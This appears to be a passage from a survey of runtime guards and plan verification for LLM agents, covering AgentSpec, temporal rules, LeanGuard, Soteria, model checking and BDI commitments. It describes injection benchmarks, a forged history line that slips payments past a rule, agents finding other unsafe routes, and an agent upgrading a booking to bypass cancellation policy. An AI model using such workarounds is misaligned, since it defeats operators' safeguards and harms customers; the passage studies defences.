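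Part of the classical remedy would work for LLM agents. If a developer specifies what a tool's output should look like, the scaffold can reject a negative stock count with a one-line test, however the model interprets the count. A wrong but possible price would pass a similar test, and catching it would require a second source for the price.

### Rules with a trigger, a condition and a response

A call can also be unacceptable even though all its assumptions are true. If someone asks an LLM agent to send $100 to Bob, Bob exists and the account has enough money, the payment will work, but it may go to the wrong Bob. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, use this example to introduce a small language for rules that the scaffold enforces. Their rule reads:

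```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here a request to transfer money. The check is a condition that a short program evaluates, and the exclamation mark means "not". If the recipient isn't a family member, the scaffold carries out the response, here asking the user. Other possible responses are to stop the run, take a prepared action instead, or notify the model of the violation so that it can choose a different action. Rules can also fire when the state of the world changes or when the agent is about to finish.

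Such a rule is part of the scaffold, not the context, so compaction can't remove it. A developer could write the approval condition from the message 41 example this way, with "archive or delete" as the trigger.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three domains. In the first, they gave 750 risky instructions in 25 categories to an agent that writes and runs Python code. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. The rules flagged nothing in two categories, because the agent's code didn't contain the flaw that the instructions asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was false even though every instruction was risky.

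With the rules, a simulated household robot carried out no dangerous tasks in any of the ten hazard categories, down from as many as 79% of the tasks in a category. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which let the robot pour liquid only onto things on a list of suitable objects, prevented 96 dangerous cases. In the third domain, a simulated self-driving car using rules from an earlier project obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios.

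Evaluating the conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds for a typical run of the code agent, so the delay is negligible. The success rates warrant more caution, because the researchers wrote the code rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. The results show that the language can express useful rules, but they provide much less evidence about dangers that nobody described beforehand.

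### Rules about the whole history

Some rules depend on what happened earlier in the run. Take "no payment after reading untrusted text unless the user has approved it". The same payment can be allowed in one run and forbidden in another, so the monitor needs a record of the agent's past actions and a way to refer to them. Temporal logic provides this. If ◆ means "at some earlier point", the rule for every payment *p* is

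pay(*p*) ∧ ◆untrusted → ◆approved(*p*),

where "untrusted" is true at any step when the agent reads text from an outsider. Suppose the agent opens a stranger's email and then requests a payment that the user hasn't approved. The left side of the formula is true and the right side is false, so the payment breaks the rule. If the agent has read nothing from outsiders, the left side is false and the payment can go ahead.

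Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested rules of this kind on recordings of earlier runs. Some came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in emails, files and other text that an agent reads. Others came from STAC, a collection of attacks in which each tool call seems harmless and only the whole chain does harm. The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for one type of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device or configuration.

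The rules flagged 347 of the 483 STAC attacks, or 71.8%, and 70.1% of the AgentDojo attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o. In about three quarters of the AgentDojo detections, the first alarm came before the final harmful call, and in the rest it came at that call. But the rules also flagged 36 of 123 ordinary AgentDojo runs, a false-alarm rate of 29.3% (95% confidence interval 22% to 38%). In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of ordinary runs, because ordinary banking tasks also involve paying people.

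The 29.3% figure is weak evidence about temporal rules as such. In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again, so none of the 6,899 recorded GPT-4o runs contains an approval. The condition "approved earlier" was therefore always false, and the rules flagged every action of a risky type. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose users take part throughout, they found that 52.5% of the recorded runs contain an approval before the agent changes anything. A fair test would need both attacks and users who can approve actions, and none of these benchmarks has both.

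A more specific rule, using information that the recordings did contain, flagged a payment only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's earlier records. Compared with the general rule on payments, it cut false alarms on ordinary banking runs from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell from 79% to 70%. The false-alarm figures come from only 25 runs with GPT-4o. Across 700 ordinary banking runs with many models, however, the specific rule removed 75 false alarms and added none, because it flagged only payments that the general rule also flagged.

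This rule relies on its record of past recipients, which an attacker may be able to write to. The researchers planted one line of text, formatted like an entry in the account history, that named the attacker as a past recipient. With that line in place, the rule passed 94% of the payments it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to accept a past recipient only if it appeared in the response to a lookup the agent had actually made. This stopped the attack without changing detection or false alarms. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still get past the rule.

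### Blocking calls during a run

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested temporal rules on live agents. Unlike recordings, live tests can show what an agent does after a guard refuses a call. Before each tool call, their guard reads the current state of the database, adds its own log of earlier events, and evaluates rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. If any information a rule needs is missing, the guard refuses the call. They proved that the guard allows a call only when the rules permit it, assuming that the state reports are accurate and that every call with consequences goes through the guard.

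They ran five Qwen models on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. With the guard, the number of calls that broke the rules and changed the database fell from at least 33 to zero. Overall task success fell from 72.7% without the guard to 68.9% when its refusals gave no reason. When refusals named the rule and suggested what to do, success was 70.9%, and the difference from 72.7% could be due to chance.

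On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the guard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. It also cut success on ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the agents had permission to read but not to change anything. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because they rarely require changes. On those, the guard cut the attack success rate from 55.1% to 2.4% and left success on ordinary tasks at about 75%.

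Sankar and colleagues also tried a small-scale version of plan repair. When a call was refused because of a wrong argument, a program searched for a similar call that the rules would allow. It found one in 88 of 252 cases, typically within 2 milliseconds. Most of these repairs redirected a refund to the original payment method. The program ran on recorded refusals, so the agents never received its suggestions.

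Blocking an agent's unsafe actions doesn't guarantee that it will finish its job properly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how people specify, verify and enforce rules for agents. In one study, a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The reviewers note that this result comes from a single study and needs replication.

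Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) report the opposite effect in *NOMOS*, where their guard raised success on the airline tasks in τ²-bench from 39.2% to 47.6%. This may be partly because the benchmark rewards leaving the database unchanged. With Llama 3.3 as the agent, the guard doubled success to 46.8%, or 117 of 250 runs. But the agent made only 28 changes to the database across all 250 runs, so at least 89 of its successes involved no change. A guard that blocks most actions will do well on such tasks but badly on tasks that require action.

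A guard can reduce wasted attempts by blocking any call that would leave the agent unable to complete the task within the rules. *MENTOR* (2026) describes such a guard. It can also reply with the step that has to come first, and it stops the agent from declaring the task done while required steps remain. Like a PLANEX kernel, the test for blocking a call covers the rest of the task as well as the next action.

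These guards are all meant to make violations impossible, an approach that researchers on multi-agent systems call regimentation. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) takes regimentation furthest, by restricting the model's output during generation so that the model can produce only compliant tool calls. The classical alternative is to let the agent act and penalize violations afterwards, but penalties are an odd fit for an LLM agent. Its operator can withdraw permissions or use the incident in training, but neither reverses a payment. Prevention therefore suits irreversible actions, with later review for matters that no program can judge in advance, such as whether a letter to a customer was misleading.

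### Shell commands and free text

Checks of this kind transfer well to a tool such as "send money", which has a few named arguments and a known effect, but badly to a shell. A shell runs any command the model writes, and nobody can list the effects of every possible command. For example, a check that looks for "rm", the usual command for deleting a file, can miss an agent that deletes the file from a Python script or copies something else over it.

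A developer then has to choose between missing some harmful actions and blocking some harmless ones. AgentSpec's rules for code check the program text for suspicious patterns, so they can miss a program that does the same thing in an unfamiliar way. LeanGuard blocks any tool whose effects it can't determine. In the DTap attacks, such tools accounted for 13% of the calls it stopped. Blocking them all is safe, but it would make a coding agent nearly useless. Developers can also restrict which files and networks the shell can reach, which limits the damage without anyone having to predict what a command will do.

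Free text causes a similar problem, because the harm depends on what the words mean. Some of the DTap attacks aimed to make the agent tell a customer something harmful without making a forbidden tool call. In the customer-service and travel tasks, these attacks still succeeded 30.2% of the time with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it. *MENTOR* uses a second language model to turn text into facts that its rules can test. This lets the rules cover more cases, but each verdict then depends on that model reading the text correctly.

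### Who writes the preconditions?

The researchers who built Shakey's planner also described the robot's actions. A company that deploys an LLM agent usually starts with a policy in English, which somebody has to turn into conditions that a program can test. For τ²-bench, Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean to cover 43 tools. A language model wrote the first draft, and people corrected it.

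Yu and colleagues measured the errors a model makes when it translates a policy into rules and nobody corrects them by hand. Their system prompts the model for rules, then tests each one against the list of tools. In the tests, 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline policy and 7 of 53 for the retail policy could not have worked as written.

Some of the faults would have stopped the agent from working. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login, so no conversation could have started. Another rule required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight's status. A much larger model made the same types of mistakes. One of its rules required a login in the airline tasks, which have no login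 tool, so it would have blocked all 14 tools.

These faults are easy to find because the rule contradicts the list of tools. A rule can also run without errors but enforce the wrong condition. A telecom company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but in an early version the model produced a rule that forbade payment requests when a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying successful runs from an agent without a guard. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those runs.

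After these checks, the rules cut the share of database changes that broke policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retail agent. The researchers measured this with a separate set of hand-written rules. Someone has to interpret a policy before a program can enforce it, and the researchers had to do so even for these rules. The airline policy requires the customer's confirmation before a change, which they took to mean one confirmation per change. If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the airline agent's violation rate without a guard is 36.8% instead of 66.3%.

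Another test of rules written by a model supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules from examples. The rules caught 87% of risky programs and prevented five of the eight driving violations. For the household robot they report 95.56%, which they call precision in one place and the share of dangerous cases caught in another. These are different measures, so the figure is hard to interpret. The individual mistakes are more informative. When asked to prevent harmful pouring, o1 banned all pouring, including watering plants. Its rule on sensitive files covered only the files named in the examples.

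Writing full descriptions of actions may be harder still. In their review, Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models translated English into PDDL, the standard language for describing the preconditions and effects that classical planners use. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. They rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low because each rests on one or two studies.

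A guard can apply its rules consistently and still have the wrong rules, as *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes about its own guard. Missing rules are harder to notice than overly strict ones, which usually become obvious because the agent keeps failing at ordinary work. In the retail test, Yu and colleagues' guard let through 40 changes that broke the policy, and 21 of them broke two clauses for which the system had never produced a rule.

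## Can a plan be proved safe before it is carried out?

Most of the guards in the previous section check one tool call at a time, just before it runs. By then the agent may already have done something it can't undo and have no permitted way left to finish the job. If a program could examine every course a plan might take before the agent acts, it could reject a bad plan while there is still nothing to undo.

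### Exploring every reachable state

Model checking is the best-known method of this kind. A model checker takes a property that should hold and a model of a system, which defines the system's possible states and the steps between them. Starting from the initial state, it follows every possible step from each state it reaches. If it finds a violation, it prints the steps that led there. If it runs out of new states without finding a violation, it has proved the property for that model.

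Suppose an agent should archive a message only after the user approves. A model with three yes-or-no facts (the agent has a request, the user has approved, the message is in the archive) has at most eight states, and a computer can quickly check them all. Each additional fact doubles the maximum, so twenty facts allow about a million states and forty allow about a trillion. Researchers call this growth "state explosion", and they must leave details out of their models to limit it.

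For some BDI agents, the checker can examine the same code that the agent will run. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes this for GWENDOLEN, a BDI programming language. The check takes place before the agent runs, so it doesn't slow the agent down. It can test, for example, whether the agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination.

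The word "believe" matters here. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, applied model checking to agents for search and rescue, satellites and adaptive cruise control. They didn't model the outside world in detail. Instead, they listed the perceptions an agent could receive and had the checker try every combination, so that the result would hold whatever the sensors reported. This changes what the checker proves. If □ means "at every future moment" and **B** means "the agent believes", the usual safety property is

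□ ¬bad,

and theirs is

□ **B** ¬bad.

The first formula requires that nothing bad ever happens, while the second requires only that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. Dennis and colleagues write that their guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects". If a car's radar misses the vehicle ahead, the car can still crash, even with a proof that it never chooses to speed up when it believes the road is blocked.

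They defend this restriction by arguing that any proof about the real world depends on a model of the world, which may contain assumptions that neither the users nor the modellers notice. When the proof leaves the world out, engineers have to state an assumption such as "the radar detects every vehicle within 100 metres" separately before they can draw conclusions from it. When software replaces a pilot or driver, it also matters whether the software would make the same choice as a person with the same information, and the proof addresses that question.

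This division of labour is sensible when somebody else has tested the radar. It helps much less when false beliefs are the most likely cause of failure. That may be the case for LLM agents, which often accept wrong answers from their tools.

### Too many paths to test

The usual alternative to proof is testing, which runs the program on selected cases. Michael Winikoff and Stephen Cranefield, in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (2014), counted the paths through BDI programs to see how much testing could cover. There were far too many to test them all, and failure handling increased the number much more than they had expected. When one plan fails, a BDI agent typically tries another for the same goal, so each possible failure multiplies the paths that can follow.

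A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose every goal has two plans, which the agent can try in either order. If each plan can succeed in *s* ways and fail in *f* ways, then the goal can succeed in

2*s* + 2*fs*

ways, because either the first plan works or it fails and the second works. The goal can fail in 2*f*² ways. For plans that consist of one action, *s* and *f* are both 1, which gives 4 successful paths and 2 failures.

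A larger plan that pursues two of these goals in sequence can succeed in 4 × 4 = 16 ways and fail in 2 + 4 × 2 = 10, so a goal with two such plans has 352 successful paths and 200 failures. Adding one more level produces a program with only 32 actions but about 27 billion paths. If the agent gave up on a goal as soon as one plan failed, the same program would have 344 paths.

Model checking avoids some of this work because many paths pass through the same state, and the checker explores onward from each state only once. For LLM agents, even counting the paths is usually impossible. *AgentAssay* (2026) notes that an open-ended agent may have infinitely many, and borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If tests have produced *d* different paths, of which *f*₁ appeared once and *f*₂ appeared twice, the estimated total is *d* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). With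 40 paths, 30 of them seen once and 5 seen twice, the estimate is 130, so the tests have covered about 31% of them. That can help a tester decide whether to continue, but it doesn't show that the estimated 90 unseen paths are safe.

### Safety rules inside a planner

A planner can also apply safety rules while it builds a plan, so that it never produces an unsafe one. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) proposed two kinds of rule for this. In one of its examples, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

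Their stronger rule, "dont-disturb", forbids the agent to make a condition false if it was true at the start. For the disk example, the condition *C*(*f*) is "file *f* is on tape, or file *f* still exists". If *W*₀ is the state of the world at the start and *W*ⱼ is the state after action *j*, a safe plan must satisfy

if *C*(*f*) holds in *W*₀, then *C*(*f*) holds in *W*ⱼ

for every file and every action. The agent doesn't have to repair violations that existed before it began. This also means that the rules can never contradict one another, since an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them.

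The weaker rule, "restore", lets the agent break a condition temporarily as long as it holds again at the end. For example, an agent might unpack compressed files to search them and then compress them again. If rules and orders conflict, "dont-disturb" overrides the user's order, which overrides "restore".

When the planner checks the action "delete paper.tex", it compares the action's effects with each "dont-disturb" rule and finds that the deletion is harmful unless the file is on tape. It then has up to four options. It can go ahead if the effect was already true at the start. If the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, it can plan to avoid them. It can add steps that keep the rule satisfied, or it can reject the action. Here the file exists and deletion always removes it, so the planner must either copy the file to tape first or find another way to free space.

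Weld and Etzioni kept the rules simple so that this comparison would be fast. They had considered having the agent prove in a general temporal logic that each action was harmless, but that would have taken too much computation. Their treatment of "restore" is also a compromise. The planner first finds a plan for the user's goal and then adds steps to clean up. If it can't achieve a clean-up goal, it abandons that goal rather than going back to choose a tidier plan.

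For Summer Yue's inbox, a "dont-disturb" rule could require each message to stay in the inbox unless she has approved moving it. The planner would then reject any plan that moved a message without approval. It also couldn't count on getting her approval, because Weld and Etzioni's method assumes that every action has a predictable result and that only the agent changes anything. The method also assumes complete and correct information about the starting state. An agent that shares an inbox with its owner can't rely on any of these assumptions.

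### The Remote Agent

NASA's Remote Agent was software that planned and carried out activities on the Deep Space One spacecraft. It is an unusually clear example of what can happen when researchers verify part of an agent and engineers then run all of it. In April and May 1997, two years before the software took control of the spacecraft, researchers checked part of its executive, the component that ran the plans. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes this work and what followed.

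The executive ran several tasks at once, and they could conflict if, for example, one needed the camera on while another needed it off. A task therefore had to lock a property such as "camera on" before relying on it. A background process called the daemon waited until something changed, then compared the locks with the spacecraft's recorded state. If a locked property no longer held, the tasks that depended on it were supposed to stop.

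The researchers turned about 3,000 lines of Lisp into a 500-line model for SPIN, a model checker. Writing the model took twelve person-weeks, and checking it took about one week. They tested whether tasks always released their locks before ending and whether every task that relied on a broken property would stop. SPIN typically explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states in at most 20 seconds.

The work revealed five errors, all of which the paper's abstract calls concurrency errors. These arise when processes running at the same time take their steps in an unlucky order. But the main text describes four such errors and one harmless inefficiency, in which some code ran twice. The developers said that testing would probably not have found the errors.

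One of them was in the daemon, which checked whether anything had changed before going to sleep. If a change arrived between the check and the sleep, the daemon missed it and slept anyway. The researchers suggested putting both steps in a critical section, a stretch of code that other processes can't interrupt.

On 17 May 1999, the Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft. At about 7 am the next day, engineers noticed that it hadn't shut down the ion engine as planned. Two processes in the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other. The cause was the same gap between checking and sleeping, in a different part of the executive. The error had never appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground. The spacecraft was otherwise healthy, and the team ended the run with about 70% of the experiment's objectives complete.

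Havelund and colleagues then tried to find the error without being told where it was. They got the code on a Friday, picked out about 700 suspicious lines by reading it, and by Sunday had a small model in which the checker found the deadlock. Several of them recognised the pattern from 1997, which helped.

The researchers give two reasons why the first check hadn't prevented the failure. The check was meant to evaluate the method, so they lacked the resources to cover the whole executive, and programmers wrote the faulty code after the study had ended. The 1997 result applied only to the modeled code as it stood then. Even for that code, the check was incomplete, because the researchers simplified the program informally and acknowledge that they may have left out some errors.

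Partial verification was still worth doing because it found real bugs, but it was more useful for finding bugs than for certifying the whole system. The 1997 finding also gave reason to suspect any other code that checked for events and then slept, and searching for that pattern before the flight might have prevented the deadlock. The spacecraft's protection didn't depend on any of these proofs, because a single command from the ground or the onboard fault protection could switch the Remote Agent off completely.

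### Soteria: checking a plan that a language model writes

An LLM agent has no plan library or decision rules that a checker could read. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the model write its plan in a small programming language before calling any tools, so that other programs can check the plan.

The setup happens once for each domain, such as airline bookings. A language model drafts rules from the company's policy and a contract for each tool, which gives the tool's preconditions and what its result guarantees. People then compare the drafts with the policy clause by clause and correct them. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules.

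A plan consists of states connected by steps. In one example, a customer asks to cancel a reservation, and the model writes this plan:

| State | Step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| **Look up** | Get the reservation | Check age |
| **Check age** | Calculate the hours since booking | Decide |
| **Decide** | None | Cancel if 24 hours or less, otherwise Refuse |
| **Cancel** | Cancel the reservation | Done |

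The policy also requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip. As a formula, the rule is

∀*c* ∈ Cancel, ∃*c*′ ∈ NoFlown : *c*′ ≺ *c* ∧ res(*c*′) = res(*c*) ∧ result(*c*′) = true.

Every cancellation must come after a check on the same reservation that confirmed no flight has been flown. The plan contains no such check, so Soteria rejects it.

To reach this verdict, Soteria uses a verification program called Dafny. Soteria works forward through the plan and builds a formula for everything known at each state, such as the contract's guarantees about the calculated hours. Dafny then tries to prove that every tool call satisfies its preconditions, that the plan never gets stuck, and that every path to an end state follows the policy. The plan can't get stuck at "Decide" because any number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24. The proof covers all possible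 reservations, so there's no need to test them individually.

If a proof fails, the model receives the error and can revise its plan up to eight times. If the retries run out, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan. The model can also build plans from smaller ones that Soteria has already verified. With these sub-plans, 65 of 68 planning rounds ended in a verified plan, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

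The model then carries out the task, using the plan as a checklist that gets shorter as results come in. By default, the model doesn't have to follow the plan. A runtime monitor checks each call against the policy rules and blocks any violation, and the checklist shows the model the planned step instead. If a tool's result breaks the tool's contract, Soteria aborts the run, because the proof relied on that contract. A stricter mode allows only the steps in the plan.

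He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks and recorded no violations. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0% of the airline tasks within the rules, compared with 56.0% for the best alternative. On the retail tasks it completed 90.4%, compared with 46.5% for the best alternative, which was using no guard.

The absence of violations is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers counted violations using the same rules that the monitor enforces, and they corrected and added rules while auditing the results. A test on the airline tasks, in which they added Soteria's parts one at a time, is more informative. In that test, "success" means completing a task without a violation.

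| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan only** | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| **With proof** | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| **With proof and sub-plans** | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| **With monitor as well** | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

The proof prevented few violations by itself, partly because the model could depart from the plan, and the monitor prevented the rest. None of the four versions combined the monitor with an unproved plan, so the test doesn't measure how much the proof adds once a monitor is in place. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec, which enforces rules at runtime without a plan, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

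Soteria seems to help partly by telling a cautious model when to act. Without a guard, Opus made the expected change in only 57% of the retail tasks that required one, and in 23 tasks it transferred the customer to a human. With Soteria, it made the change every time. But on Toolathlon, a set of long jobs with files and documents, Opus completed 30.2% of the tasks without a guard, counting those with violations, and only 18.6% with Soteria.

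Proof has a clearer advantage when a rule requires the agent to follow one action with another. One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor has no grounds to block the write, and if the agent never reads the file back, the monitor can only report the violation at the end of the task. Before the agent writes anything, a plan checker can reject a plan that omits the read.

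With Opus, Soteria raised the average cost of an airline task from $0.32 without a guard to $0.80, because it makes a new plan each time the customer replies. On Toolathlon, which needs only one plan per task, the average fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

### A language model as critic

An easier option is to have a language model read the plan and look for mistakes. This needs no formal rules and works on plans in ordinary English. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which four models critiqued plans over repeated rounds of revision. The best score for finding errors was 90%, and the best for avoiding false alarms was 100%. Revisions settled within three rounds in 96.5% of cases.

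Even at its best, a critic missed one error in ten. A plan that has stopped changing may still be wrong, because the critic may have failed to find the remaining errors. Dantas and colleagues rate the study at high risk of bias. They also report that Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises its own output, improved plans by about 20%, but they rate the certainty of that figure as very low. They warn that a model that writes an unsafe plan may also defend it during self-criticism.

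In a related comparison from the Soteria experiments, the model judged each of its own proposed actions against the full policy. Opus committed 11 violations on the airline tasks both with this judge and with no guard. For GPT-5.4-mini, the judge cut airline violations from 29 to 23, but retail violations rose from 25 to 28. A separate, stronger judge might do better, and one that read the whole plan could catch problems that aren't visible in a single action. LLM judges are probably most useful for requirements that nobody can write as a formula.

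### From a request to a formal rule

A model checker can approve an unsafe plan without any warning if the rule it checks was translated into the wrong formula. In the PDDL benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, most translations had the wrong meaning, but 96.1% of GPT-4o's were well formed, so a syntax check would have missed most of the errors. For temporal logic, they report accuracy between 44.4% and 86.11%, depending on how the translation tool resolved ambiguities.

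One airline task shows how subtle such errors can be. An agent without a guard upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, then cancelled it. He and colleagues describe this as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, although the benchmark gave it full marks. Soteria would have blocked the cancellation because the agent had skipped the check for flown flights. But the published formula for eligibility requires only that an earlier lookup showed business class. An agent could therefore satisfy both cancellation rules by upgrading the reservation, looking it up again, checking for flown flights and then cancelling. To close this gap, someone would have to anticipate it and write a rule that used the cabin class at the start of the conversation.

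Soteria's proofs cover tool contracts, progress and company policy, but not the customer's own request, which Soteria doesn't translate into a rule. If a customer has two reservations and both are eligible for cancellation, a plan that cancels the wrong one could pass. With Opus, 12% of the airline tasks failed without any rule violation.

### When the model of the tools is incomplete

Soteria's proofs assume that each tool behaves as its contract describes. The runtime check on results can expose a false contract, but only after the tool has run and only for effects that the contract mentions. If cancelling a reservation also erased the customer's loyalty points and the contract omitted this, the plan would pass and the monitor wouldn't raise an alarm.

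An agent can also follow a correct contract while relying on outdated information. The rule on flown flights requires a check before cancellation but doesn't limit how long before. If the plane takes off in between, the agent has followed the rule and still cancelled a trip that has begun. Dennis and colleagues' proofs for BDI agents have the same limitation, since they cover only what an agent does with the information it has. Rereading the reservation at the moment of cancellation would catch the change, so a verified plan still needs the kind of guard that Zheng and colleagues tested.

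Shell commands are as hard to describe in a contract as in a runtime rule. Plan length is also a problem. Dantas and colleagues found that existing verified systems handled plans of about 5 to 30 actions, while a long programming task can involve hundreds. Soteria also rejects any plan that loops back to an earlier state, so it would reject one that simply retries until the tests pass.

Developers can still verify the scaffold, which is an ordinary program. In one approach from Dantas and colleagues' review, they assume the language model might produce any output and check whether the scaffold still follows its rules. AgentProof checks the fixed workflows that some developers build around their models. Of 18 workflows, 55% failed a rule about human approval steps. The check takes less than a second for workflows with up to 5,000 nodes, so developers with a fixed workflow have little reason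 to skip it.

### Does approval survive a new plan?

An agent may have to replan if something changes after a person or a proof has approved its plan. A proof applies only to the plan it examined, so the new plan needs a new proof. A computer can sometimes do this quickly. Soteria produces and checks a new plan each time the customer replies, and its planner typically takes less than three seconds. But a plan may be only partly verified if the retries run out, so a later plan may have weaker support than the first. Dantas and colleagues list verified replanning as an open problem, because nearly all the systems they reviewed could only block a violation or abort.

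A person can't renew approval every few seconds, so it matters what they have approved. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, describes a useful example from the Remote Agent mission. After the deadlock, the team took about ten hours to design and test a new six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives. It also prepared a patch for the bug. The mission's managers accepted the scenario but refused the patch, because it had been tested too little and a second deadlock seemed very unlikely. The scenario ran with the faulty code still in place and met all the remaining objectives.

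The managers trusted a familiar program to handle new goals, but they didn't trust new code. Tests before the flight gave them some basis for trusting the program. The team had identified 25 moments when a change in timing would alter the plan's structure. It ran 88 tests at, near and between those moments and found two bugs. The tests also indicated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible start times, and the team prepared procedures for that case.

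Usually, though, someone who approves an LLM agent's plan has read one list of actions, and nobody has tested what the model will propose if it has to replan halfway through. Their approval shouldn't extend to actions that weren't on the list. A stable repair, which keeps most of the original plan, at least leaves them less to review.

Users could instead approve a limit, such as "archive newsletters from these three senders and delete nothing". This works much like a "dont-disturb" rule. The scaffold can check any new plan against the limit and return to the user only when the plan would exceed it. It also has to check each action as it happens, since the model may not follow the plan it wrote. The scaffold needs to store each approval with the exact plan or limit it covers. If it stores only "approved", it can wrongly apply the user's approval of an old plan to a new one.

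## What is a commitment, and when should an agent reconsider it?

BDI researchers call an agent's persistence in pursuing a goal its commitment. An agent that adopts a goal needs to record the conditions for dropping it. Otherwise it may keep working for somebody who has changed their mind, or abandon a job that somebody still wants. BDI research has examined which events should release an agent from a commitment, and how often the agent should stop to check for them.

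### What intentions are for

An agent with unlimited time wouldn't need commitments, because it could work out the best action again at every moment. In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Michael Bratman argued that people instead settle on partial plans and fill in the details later. Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, gives the example of someone who has decided to be at the airport at 6 pm and so doesn't have to keep considering all day whether to spend that hour in a café.

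Bratman gave intentions three roles. Suppose Dana asks an office assistant program to book a meeting room for a client's visit on Thursday at 2 pm, and the program adopts this as an intention. First, the program has to work out how to do it, for example by finding out which rooms hold eight people. It wouldn't have to do this for a desire it hadn't adopted as an intention. Second, the intention rules out conflicting options. If room 4 is the only suitable one, the program can't agree to lend it to the training team for the same hour. Third, the program has to track whether it has succeeded. If the booking system returns an error, it tries again or looks for another room.

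Keeping track of success also separates what an agent intends from what it merely expects. A patient who goes to the dentist for a filling expects pain but doesn't intend it. If the dentist can't do the filling that day, she makes another appointment, but she doesn't go back because the filling was painless.

### A goal with conditions for dropping it

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, expressed these ideas in logic by stating exactly when an agent may drop a goal. Their central concept is the persistent goal. In the notation below, BEL means "the agent believes", GOAL means "the agent has the goal", ◇ means "at some point from now on" and □ means "always from now on". An agent has *p* as a persistent goal if

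BEL(¬*p*) ∧ GOAL(◇*p*) ∧ (GOAL(◇*p*) until [BEL(*p*) ∨ BEL(□¬*p*)]).

Let *p* be "Dana has a room for Thursday". The assistant believes she has no room, has the goal that she gets one, and will keep that goal until it believes either that she has a room or that she never will get one.

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, call this kind of commitment fanatical. If Dana changes her mind, her message doesn't give her a room or make one impossible to get, so the assistant has to carry on. A second version of the definition adds a reason, *q*, and lets the goal lapse when the agent comes to believe that *q* is false:

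GOAL(◇*p*) until [BEL(*p*) ∨ BEL(□¬*p*) ∨ BEL(¬*q*)].

If *q* is "Dana wants a room", the assistant can drop the goal as soon as it learns that she doesn't. But suppose *q* is "the client is visiting on Thursday", and Dana withdraws her request because she would rather meet the client in a café. The client is still visiting, so the assistant still has to book a room. If users are supposed to be able to redirect an agent, the designer has to give it a reason that refers to what they want now, not only to the facts that led them to ask.

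Levesque and colleagues mostly use *q* to tie a smaller goal to a larger one. The assistant wants a list of free rooms so that it can book one, and it wants to book one because Dana wants a room. When she withdraws her request, the assistant drops the goal of booking a room, and the goal of listing free rooms then loses its reason. They suggest that a better scheme would also have priorities that change over time, so that an agent could drop a goal that conflicts with a more important one.

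An intention to act is a special case of a persistent goal, in which the agent aims to have done the action while believing throughout that it was doing it. If the assistant books a room by accident while testing a form, it hasn't carried out its intention to book one. It can still drop the intention, because Dana now has her room, which was the larger goal.

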